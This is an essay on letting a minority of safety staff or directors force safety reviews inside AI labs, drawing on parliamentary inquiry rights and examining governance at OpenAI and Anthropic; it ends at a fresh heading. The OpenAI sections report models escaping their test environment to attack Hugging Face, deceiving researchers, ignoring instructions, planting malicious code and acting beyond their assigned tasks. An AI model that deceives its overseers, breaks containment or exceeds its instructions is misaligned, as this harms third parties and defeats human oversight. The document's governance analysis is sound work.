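# Minority rights to force a safety review inside an AI lab

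## What it means to let a minority force a review

A minority inquiry right lets a stated fraction of a body, smaller than half, compel an investigation against the majority's wishes. Parliaments have the longest experience with it. Article 44 of the German constitution, for example, obliges the federal parliament to open an inquiry when a quarter of its members demand one. The right covers only the investigation, and the majority still decides what to do about the findings. Such a right could also apply inside AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab could give it to a minority of its directors or to its safety staff, meaning the employees who test models for danger, design safeguards or advise on release.

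Suppose a lab has twenty safety staff and a new model that the chief executive wants to ship on Monday. Fifteen of the staff think the model is ready, but the other five disagree because they suspect the tests missed a way to bypass the safeguards meant to stop it from helping someone build a biological weapon. What those five can do depends on the rules they work under.

Suppose five members of a group of twenty at an AI lab have a safety concern about a model the lab plans to release. If they can only advise, they can write a memo, but the chief executive can ignore it and release the model. Whistleblowing lets them take the concern to a regulator or, as a last resort, to the press, and a good whistleblower law forbids the lab from punishing them for it. But the law usually doesn't require anyone to investigate by a given date, and the model may have been in use for months by the time an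 outsider understands the problem. A veto would let the five block the release permanently, even if their fifteen colleagues and the board disagreed. Under a minority inquiry right, they can sign a demand for a review. Somebody must then examine the tests, with access to the records, and report to the people who decide on the release, though the chief executive can still release the model after reading the report.

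### The parts of the right

A lab could adopt a rule of this kind that changed almost nothing, depending on how it settles the details. It has to decide whether safety staff, all employees, or directors may trigger a review. It also has to set the trigger threshold, the number or share of those people who must join a demand before the review has to start. If the threshold is a quarter of the safety team, five members of a team of twenty can force a review. If management then moves ten more engineers onto the team, the same five make up only a sixth of it and fall short, so the definition of the group matters as much as the fraction.

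Someone also has to write the question that the review will answer. If the question is whether the team followed its testing procedure, the answer could be yes even though the minority is right that the safeguard fails. In British public inquiries, ministers control the question and much else. They set up the inquiry, appoint the chair, define the terms of reference and can close it early, according to the Institute for Government's *European Parliamentary Committees of Inquiry*. A lab that let its chief executive choose the investigator and write the question would be copying the British arrangement, which falls far short of a minority right.

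The investigator also needs evidence. Evidence rights are the minority's power, once an inquiry is open, to demand documents and call witnesses. In a lab they would have to cover test logs, internal messages, the engineers who ran the tests and probably the model itself. Parliaments differ widely in how far these rights go. France can fine or even imprison a witness who stays away without a valid excuse, while in Finland attendance is voluntary. *Der zwingende Minderheitsantrag zur Einsetzung eines Parlamentarischen Untersuchungsausschusses* (Szabó, 2015) compares the European parliaments that let a minority compel an inquiry. It concludes that the right to open one is useless unless the minority can also obtain evidence against the majority's will.

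The right also needs suspensive effect, which means that the disputed action must wait while the review or appeal runs. Without it, the launch may happen before the five receive the report. Finally, the right needs an enforcement body, which is a court, regulator or other outsider that decides disputes about the right and can compel compliance. Otherwise management would decide any dispute about its own obligations.

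### Weber's argument for a right of the minority

Parliaments in several countries could already investigate before the First World War, but a minority could only ask for an investigation, and the majority decided whether to hold one. The argument for letting a minority force one came from the German sociologist Max Weber, in *Parliament and Government in Germany* (1918). He started from the complaint that the Reichstag, the parliament of the German Empire, could criticise the government but had no means of finding out what it was doing.

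Weber argued that officials run a modern state from day to day and that their power rests on knowledge. Some of this knowledge comes from technical training, which a parliament can match by cross-examining experts. The rest is what he called *Dienstwissen*, or official information, the concrete facts of a case that reach only people inside the administration. Officials keep these facts to themselves by declaring them secret, and Weber called official secrecy "merely a device to protect the administration from control". To obtain the facts, a parliament needs access to files, inspections on the spot and witnesses under oath. He did not expect members to use these powers often. The right of inquiry was to be a rod in the corner, whose mere existence would make senior officials account for themselves.

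Weber took one objection from constitutional lawyers seriously. The Reichstag controlled its own procedure, so the majority could refuse an inquiry or design one that would never reach an unwelcome conclusion. He therefore wanted a minority of, say, one hundred members, about a quarter of the house, to have the right to demand an inquiry. The minority would also be entitled to sit on the committee, ask questions and submit its own report. Publicity would then counterbalance a majority that ran parliament in its own interest.

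Weber was looking ahead, since the Reichstag did not yet choose the government. *Federal Constitutional Court Defines the Power of Parliamentary Minorities* (Röben, 2002) describes how an inquiry under the monarchy set the elected parliament against the monarch's ministers. But when a parliamentary majority keeps the government in office, that majority has an interest in protecting it, which leaves the opposition as the party that wants the facts made public.

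He also allowed for real secrets. He wanted to protect military technology and the technical secrets of competing industries, and he would have left unfinished foreign-policy business to a small committee bound to confidentiality. Labs hold comparable material, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or test results that would show a reader how to misuse it. The need to keep such material confidential is a reason to limit who reads the evidence, but not to refuse the inquiry.

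The Weimar Republic, which replaced the Empire, followed Weber's proposal closely and even lowered the threshold to a fifth of the members, but it gave the minority no court to go to. The majority could therefore obstruct an inquiry. In the following sections, obstruction means steps by the majority or management that keep the right on paper but make it useless, such as narrowing the question or withholding files. Weimar also had partisan misuse, which means using the right mainly to damage a rival or gain an advantage, with little interest in the facts. Szabó writes that in the republic's last two years the Nazi party used committees of inquiry to discredit its opponents through arbitrary reports, and he suspects that gaps in the rules helped make this possible. If he is right, an outside referee protects the majority as well as the minority, so a lab's management has its own reasons to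 want one.

### Why forcing a hearing differs from deciding the outcome

Weber wrote about one parliament. The American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule developed the general theory much later, in *Submajority Rules* (2005), which named a family of rules that lawyers and political theorists had mostly overlooked. By his definition, quoted in Ekeli's *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations* (2016), a submajority rule lets a minority of a fixed size within a voting group change the status quo, however the others vote. A supermajority rule, such as a two-thirds requirement, also strengthens a minority, but only by letting it block change.

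Such rules are common. Four of the nine justices of the US Supreme Court can put a case on the Court's agenda even if the other five don't want to hear it. One fifth of the members present in either house of Congress can force a roll-call vote, which puts each member's vote on record. Minorities on House committees can call their own witnesses at hearings. These rights make the majority listen to the other side or go on record with its decision. Vermeule calls this forcing accountability upon a majority, and he thinks the institution as a whole often gains from it. The minority does not win the substantive argument by using its right. Four justices can bring a case before the Court and then lose it five to four, and a bill may well pass despite a forced roll call.

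One reason not to use such rules for final decisions is that two minorities could make contradictory ones. If any quarter of a safety staff of twenty could decide whether a model ships, five people could vote to hold it and another five to release it, and both votes would be binding. Hearings don't create this conflict, because each group can have one.

In *The Moral Force of Majority Rule*, Vermeule recalls the Condorcet jury theorem: where a question has a right answer and voters do at least slightly better than guessing, majority rule gives the best chance of finding it. Suppose the model is as likely to be ready as not, and each of the twenty staff judges independently and is right 60% of the time. A split of fifteen to five then makes "ready" about 58 times as likely as "not ready" (1.5 multiplied by itself ten times, once for each vote of the margin), so the five have less than a 2%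 chance of being right. That is too low to let them decide whether to release the model, but a 2% chance of releasing one that helps people make weapons could easily justify a fortnight's checking. The assumptions also favour the majority. If the fifteen all relied on the same summary of results while the five ran the tests themselves, the fifteen votes carry much less information than fifteen independent judgments would.

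Vermeule discusses two drawbacks of submajority rules that matter for a lab. One is that a later majority can undo what a minority starts. He answers that other rules and norms can protect the minority's decision, and that designers can reserve submajority rules for steps that are hard to reverse, above all the release of information. The second answer is useful for a lab because, even if management shut down a review in its second week, directors would still know what they had read in an interim report.

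The other drawback is that people feel pressure to follow majority rule even where the formal rules depart from it, because majority rule is simple and exceptions to it need complicated explanations. Vermeule gives an example from the US Senate in 2006, when 42 senators voted against confirming Samuel Alito to the Supreme Court. That was enough to block him with a filibuster, but they didn't. The majority had threatened to change or ignore the rule, and its call for a simple up-or-down vote put the minority under political pressure. The parallel is loose because a filibuster blocks a decision rather than forcing a review, but five employees whose fifteen colleagues want to ship would face similar pressure. A company can also rewrite an internal policy far more easily than the Senate can rewrite its rules.

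### Reviewing, delaying and vetoing

A veto is a power to stop a decision permanently, not just to delay it or have it examined. Letting any five of the twenty block a release amounts to requiring sixteen votes in favour, a supermajority rule that gives the minority power over the decision itself. A right of review alone affects only the information available. A review with suspensive effect lies between the two, because the minority blocks the release until the review ends.

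In *Constitutional Experiments* (2009), the philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli proposes letting one third of a legislature's members postpone a bill until after the next election if they believe it could seriously harm future generations. They could instead demand a referendum, which in Ekeli's later version would follow one to two years after the demand. Because the power to delay is strong, he attaches conditions to it. The minority must first present a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to make serious harm plausible before anyone has answered it. The burden of proof then shifts to those who deny the danger. If the two sides still disagree, a constitutional court decides, and it can reject the demand if it finds the case unconvincing or suspects that the minority is using the rule for strategic reasons.

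A legislature can often wait two years for a law, but a lab that held back a model for two years would have nothing left worth releasing, because its competitors would have overtaken it several times. A delay that is long compared with the useful life of the product therefore amounts to a veto. A minority's right to suspend a release during a review needs a deadline and a rule against restarting the suspension with the same complaint, so that five determined people can't use it to block the release indefinitely.

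The argument for making a release wait is also stronger when the lab could not easily reverse it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it if the review goes badly, though some harm may already have happened. Once a company has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies. Vermeule's remark about irreversible steps applies here with the roles exchanged, since the majority is about to do something that no later vote can undo.

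### From a parliament to a company

Weber saw little difference between a large firm and a government office. He called it ridiculous to imagine that clerks in one did a different kind of mental work from clerks in the other, and he described the state as an organisation in the same sense as a factory. The case for moving the right into a lab builds on that likeness. Directors learn most of what they know about a model from the managers who want to release it. Those managers would also order any inquiry, and they may have promised customers and investors a release date. A right of review would give the board facts that don't depend on management's goodwill, without changing who is responsible for the release. Much of the benefit might come without any inquiry, if managers take more care over the tests because they know that five people can demand the logs.

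But Weber gave the right to parliament, which stood outside the administration, and not to officials, whom he expected to carry out instructions conscientiously even when they disagreed. In a lab, the outvoted director is closer to his member of parliament than safety staff are, because both are formally in charge of oversight but lack facts. Safety staff often know the facts already, but nobody is obliged to listen to them. A right for staff therefore needs a separate argument, which is that the people who first see a danger should be able to bring it to those who decide.

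Publicity would also work less well in a lab than in a parliament. The findings of parliamentary inquiries are not binding, as the Institute for Government notes, and they get their influence from the attention they attract. A lab's report would contain trade secrets and perhaps dangerous details, so it would probably stay within the company. If only the executives who wanted to ship read it, it would have little influence. The rule would have to require that the report go at least to the full board, and perhaps to a regulator.

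The hardest objection is that safety staff are in a different position from a parliamentary opposition. Voters elect the opposition, and the government cannot dismiss it. It also gains from exposing the government's failures because it competes for the government's jobs. Management hires safety staff, sets their pay and can let them go. Staff are less likely to abuse the right to gain power, since embarrassing the chief executive would not win an engineer the job. In Latvia, by contrast, inquiries launched by the opposition have a reputation for seeking political gain. But staff can have other motives, such as office rivalries or a wish to slow down AI development in general, and no electorate will punish them if they take up a month of their colleagues' time with a needless review.

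Still, the greater danger is probably that people won't use the right. Five employees who must sign their names to oppose a launch date have a lot to lose, and most of the benefit would go to strangers. Directors are less exposed because their living seldom depends on the chief executive, although shareholders or fellow directors may be able to remove them. A right for staff would need to include protection against dismissal from the start, and would need an enforcement body that management does not appoint.

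## OpenAI: a board removal, a safety committee and a shelved model

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Dismissal is the strongest power a board has over a chief executive, but this attempt failed within four days. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman, who lost his board seat the same day and then resigned from the company.

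On paper, nobody could overrule the four directors, because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial business and investors such as Microsoft had no vote on who ran it. But more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Only D'Angelo kept his seat.

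The directors had a majority on the board but lost to a much larger majority of the staff. Those employees could take their skills elsewhere, and OpenAI would have been worth little without them. Many also had money at stake, because the company was arranging a sale of employee shares that valued it at about $86 billion. Giving all employees a right to demand a review would not have helped the directors. If a demand needed the support of a quarter of the 770 employees, it would have taken 193 people, and fewer than 70 had not signed the letter. Even together, they would have been more than 120 short. This is a reason to give the right to the safety staff alone, since they may be a small fraction of the workforce.

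The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings but not the full report. The lawyers found that the removal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the previous board and Altman, not from a dispute about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the previous directors had acted within their powers but had moved fast, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns.

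Toner put the emphasis elsewhere in a 2024 podcast interview, saying that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. On her account, the directors lacked the kind of information that Weber wanted the right of inquiry to provide. With a threshold of a quarter, two of the six directors could have demanded an investigation months earlier without dismissing anybody. But Toner also said that the four directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do all he could to undermine the board once he heard of it. An open demand for a review would have warned him, and he might have used the time to find a majority to remove the two who signed.

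### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to build or release. It defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

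The decision then passes through three bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. Stokel-Walker notes that "leadership" means the chief executive or someone he designates, so the decision to release a model normally rests with Altman. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can intervene.

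The advisory group only makes recommendations, so even a unanimous group cannot hold a model back if Altman disagrees. An outvoted member has even less power, as does an engineer who ran the tests but isn't in the group. Both depend on Altman or the committee taking an interest.

The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, pointed out that the text still described the company as it was before the restructuring. The framework also had no safeguards for models at the Critical level. OpenAI had planned to write them before any model reached that level, but one reached it first. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but in November Stokel-Walker was still describing the same chain from advisory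 group to chief executive to committee.

OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. On who decides on a release, it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. It gives the Safety and Security Committee a modest role, in which management presents material updates of the policy to the committee "for oversight". Not For Private Gain considers the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. For example, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to having outsiders evaluate models and stress-test safeguards, whereas under the newer policy OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from them.

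*OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team in August and moved the work into other groups. The team had tested whether models could aid a biological or cyber attack. The reorganisation may have been sensible, but if OpenAI had given a quarter of the team the right to demand a review, that right would have disappeared with the team. A rule would be more likely to survive such a change if it defined safety staff by their work rather than their department.

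### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

The committee began in May 2024 as an advisory group to the board. Altman led it with D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Nicole Seligman, according to Carrier Management (2024). Altman left the committee later that year, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

The safety committee's powers gained some outside protection in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, attached conditions to the change. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the committee can require measures up to halting a release,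 even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

That clause lets the committee stop a model for a reason the policy never mentions, without having to show that the staff misapplied the policy. This matters because a threshold only covers dangers that somebody listed in advance. The memorandum also promises the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. On these matters, committee members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests.

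Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. OpenAI must now notify the attorney general before it materially alters them, so management can't quietly change them after an inconvenient decision. Disputes under the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco. But only the attorney general and the foundation are parties to it, so an outvoted committee member would have to persuade the attorney general to take up the matter.

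The committee therefore has something close to a veto over releases, which is more than a minority inquiry right would give. But the committee holds this power collectively, so it matters how many members must agree to use it. In November 2025 its four members were Kolter and three others who also sat on the company's board, including Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command. The foundation's board set out the committee's authority in a written resolution in September 2024, and a contract with the company was to supply the right of approval. OpenAI has published neither document, so the public cannot check the committee's quorum or voting rule, or whether one member can open a review.

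OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where, unless a company chooses its own rule, a majority of a committee's members is a quorum and a majority of those present decides. A committee of four therefore needs three members present, and a decision takes two votes if three attend or three votes if all four do. Under these rules, Kolter could not open a review in the committee's name without the support of at least one colleague from the company's board. He might have an individual right to look at records, since Delaware lets any director inspect a corporation's books for a purpose connected with the job and sue if it refuses. But he is a director of the foundation, and the test results belong to the company. A right to read files also doesn't oblige anyone to investigate or delay a launch.

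The memorandum fills part of this gap. Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the same safety information as the company's directors, who depend on management for it. A broader clause requires the company to give the foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and access to models that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. This would be a strong right to evidence if fully used, but it belongs to the foundation's board as a whole, so a dissenting director would need a majority of that board to request even one test log.

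It is also unclear who would read the log. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. When lawyers asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the company does the research and ensures safety, while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". OpenAI may be lending the committee staff without announcing it. But the committee's four members are part-time directors, and without staff of their own they could hardly repeat a disputed test. They would have to choose between two accounts that both came from inside the company.

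### Two boards with mostly the same people

For most of the first year after the restructuring, Kolter was the only foundation director without a seat on the company's board. The attorneys general had required at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher who had once worked at OpenAI, as a director. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, so his appointment appears to satisfy the condition about a month before the deadline.

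If Christiano also sat on the Safety and Security Committee, the default rules would let him and Kolter win a vote at a meeting of three members. That would be the closest thing OpenAI has to a minority right, but the two could use it only when enough other members were absent.

Separate boards would not remove every conflict of interest. The foundation owns about a quarter of the company, a stake that Not For Private Gain puts at close to $200 billion. Even a director with no seat on the company's board therefore oversees a charity whose wealth rises with OpenAI's sales. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The duty to consider only the mission is meant to counter these conflicts, but outsiders can't easily tell whether directors obey it, because directors rarely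 have to explain a decision to allow a model's release.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. In 2025 Kolter declined to say whether it had ever held up a release. In May 2026 he had to answer under oath, in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He testified that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for more data before its final review, and waiting for it had delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

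The delays caused by questions come closest to a minority right to force a safety review. If a release has to wait for the committee's final review, and the review has to wait for an answer, then a request for information is enough to delay the release. Perhaps one persistent member can do this alone, since colleagues on a small committee seldom vote on whether to allow a question. But that would be a courtesy, which the others could withdraw when a launch was urgent. Kolter's testimony doesn't settle whether one member can do this, and OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether its members agreed. The absence of pushback in those cases is good news, but it also means that nobody outside knows what happens when Altman and the committee disagree.

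### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's technical report, describes several moments when someone might have demanded a review. In May a team noticed that agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) were exchanging messages when they should have been isolated, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

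Nobody has shown that a dissenting employee wanted to stop the tests, so there is no basis for saying that a minority right would have prevented the attack. Such a right only helps if some employees see the danger and demand a review. The harm came during testing, before OpenAI had released anything, so a right that applied only to releases would not have covered it. The rule would also need to let staff question training runs and risky tests.

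In August OpenAI slowed its model development for two reasons, which it gave in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and put its largest training run on hold. It also made a new monitoring system compulsory for its most capable training runs. The system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing bill. OpenAI had not been monitoring the models that escaped, because it had underestimated them.

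The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and it released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has said that the Safety and Security Committee oversees the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It has not said whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs in May and June, or whether the committee took part in the decisions to pause and restart. A committee that hears about problems only from management cannot act until management thinks there is something to report. It would have a second source of information if staff could send complaints to it directly.

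In late September OpenAI again halted training of its latest models, amid growing reports of AI agents acting outside their instructions. It also proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to document the safety of every major reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The proposal is based on the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, which other dangerous industries already use. A safety case would help a minority, since a written argument is easier to dispute than a general assurance. But somebody still has to decide whether the argument is good enough, and a dissenter needs a way to make that person examine a weak step in it.

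### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model disregarded instructions during tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions outside its assignments (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. A habit of exceeding instructions is more dangerous in a model that works this way, because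 nobody is watching each step.

These findings concern how the model behaves, while the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework concern what it can do. GPT-6 Astra had already reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI had released it with extra safeguards. The thresholds alone would therefore probably not have stopped its successor, and somebody had to judge that the behaviour was bad enough to withhold the model. The attorney general's memorandum lets the committee go beyond the thresholds in cases like this.

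It is not public whether the committee did so. Jain explained the decision, but it is not known who made it. If OpenAI followed its framework, the advisory group made a recommendation and Altman or his delegate accepted it. There is no public evidence that anyone on the staff dissented, in either direction. The findings may have been so poor that everybody agreed, in which case the decision is little evidence of how OpenAI treats disagreement. Or a few testers may have had to argue for weeks. If so, they succeeded by persuasion, without a formal right, and a future group with a weaker argument or a less receptive boss might fail.

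People could easily disagree about the bar, because it is a matter of judgement. On the day OpenAI announced its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. In simulations, Astra had created fake identities to deceive developers and slipped malicious code into open-source projects, and it carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. A tester could reasonably have asked for a review before Astra's launch too.

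### Whether a company should make this decision alone

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the journalist Jasper Jackson welcomed the decision but objected that it was left to OpenAI. His main argument is about incentives. A lab earns more if it has the best model on the market, and some users promised to switch to OpenAI's rival Anthropic when OpenAI announced the delay. Jackson argues that even if OpenAI keeps behaving well, its competitors may take advantage of the gap. He adds that OpenAI has repeatedly failed to contain its models and apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

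In OpenAI's defense, it did hold the model back. It gave up a launch that was weeks away, and the news came out at a bad time, the day before its annual developer conference. Jackson doubts the cynical view that this was a way to advertise the model's power, since investors had been reacting badly to talk about unsafe models. He gives the company a fair bit of credit. The decision and the pauses in training are evidence that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes give up revenue for safety.

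It is weaker evidence about the process, because a company whose chief executive agrees with the safety staff will make good decisions under almost any rules. The rules matter when the chief executive disagrees, and OpenAI's public record contains no such case since the committee was founded. The closest case is the events of 2023, when the people with formal authority lost.

A minority inquiry right would answer only part of Jackson's objection. OpenAI would still decide on its own releases, with the same money at stake, and if it alone adopted the right, every forced review would give its rivals time to catch up. But the right could change how much the company has to know before it decides. It might also be a useful addition to government approval, because a regulator depends on somebody inside the lab to tell it which test to look at.

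On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover dispute resolution and discussions with employees, which could give a worried engineer someone independent to talk to. Two days later, the company set out its safety requirements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Models under research must stay in contained environments, internal use requires alignment tests and close monitoring, and public release requires protection against both misuse and misbehaviour by the model.

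The assessors could carry out much of a forced review, since they have the expertise and would already be on site. But OpenAI invited them as part of a pilot. A dissenting minority could rely on them only if OpenAI made a binding commitment to let that minority call them in and to keep them on after they reported unwelcome findings.

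## Anthropic: a trust, a scaling policy and founder votes

An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The trust has up to five trustees, who own no shares in the company. The seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, control almost every other shareholder vote. This division of power dates from November 2026, when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering covered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each.

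The listing also ended some of the secrecy around the trust. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under rules Anthropic had not disclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its draft prospectus, which describes the offering to investors.

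### Who elects the board

The draft prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of stock, three of which carry votes but no share of the profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
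| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders' single Class F share is enough to win any general vote and to elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the prospectus's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use the share, its votes split in proportion to the Class A votes, so the other shareholders would decide the outcome. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days,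 while the trust's share has no expiry date.

The trust's board majority is less secure than it looks. Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, so the trust can fill only three on its own. Vacancies also weaken the majority. In early October, loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust had only three directors on the board because its fourth seat had been empty since a resignation in May. That left three directors on each side, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties.

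*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a model was unsafe, they would usually have to persuade their directors to act or replace them with others who would. The model could easily launch before they succeeded.

### Who can overrule the trust

Critics of the trust's original 2023 design worried that stockholders could overrule or abolish it. The charter in force before the listing gave stockholders no obvious way to do so. According to loops, turning the trust's special stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. Any other way to dismantle the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

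*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote through their Class E shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described these shares in September as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes them as carrying votes on specified protections. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders need the employees' support, while outside investors have too few votes to act against the founders' wishes.

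The employees' vote protects the trust only if employees would side with the trustees against the founders. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the employees sided with Sam Altman against the directors. Anthropic's staff may care more about safety, but many own shares, and they would probably face this choice just after the trust's directors had held up a valuable product.

### How Anthropic decides on a release

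Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, sets the rules for releasing a model. Under version 3.4, in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff experts assess the dangers and draft the report, and colleagues comment on gaps in the evidence. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The rules on approval don't specify who prevails if the two disagree.

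The board and the trust usually hear about the decision afterwards. They receive the Risk Report together with the internal comments, so a tester who objects in writing during drafting can expect the objection to reach people outside management. But the policy doesn't require a new Risk Report for every new model. If a model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed, the company publishes a separate analysis of its risks, and the policy doesn't require the same round of comments on that analysis.

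The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if an argument the policy calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer have the final word. For example, Anthropic could argue that releasing a Claude model that gives some help to a person building a biological weapon adds little to the danger, because a competitor already sells a model that is just as helpful. The extra check makes sense, because once one competitor has behaved recklessly, the argument could excuse almost any release. However, the policy doesn't name anyone to decide whether the argument played a major role. In practice, the chief executive and the officer will probably decide.

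The first version of the policy, from 2023, gave dissenters a firmer rule to cite. In it, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A tester could argue that a safeguard wasn't ready and that the company therefore had to stop. Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In a close race, a dissenter has to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits, which is much more open to dispute.

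The board also has a safety and risk committee. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports from the prospectus that it "helps oversee model safety and security". This describes a weaker role than that of OpenAI's committee, which can halt a release, and the scaling policy gives Anthropic's committee no part in approving releases. The committee can presumably question managers and raise concerns with the full board, which could then order a delay.

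### What a minority can force

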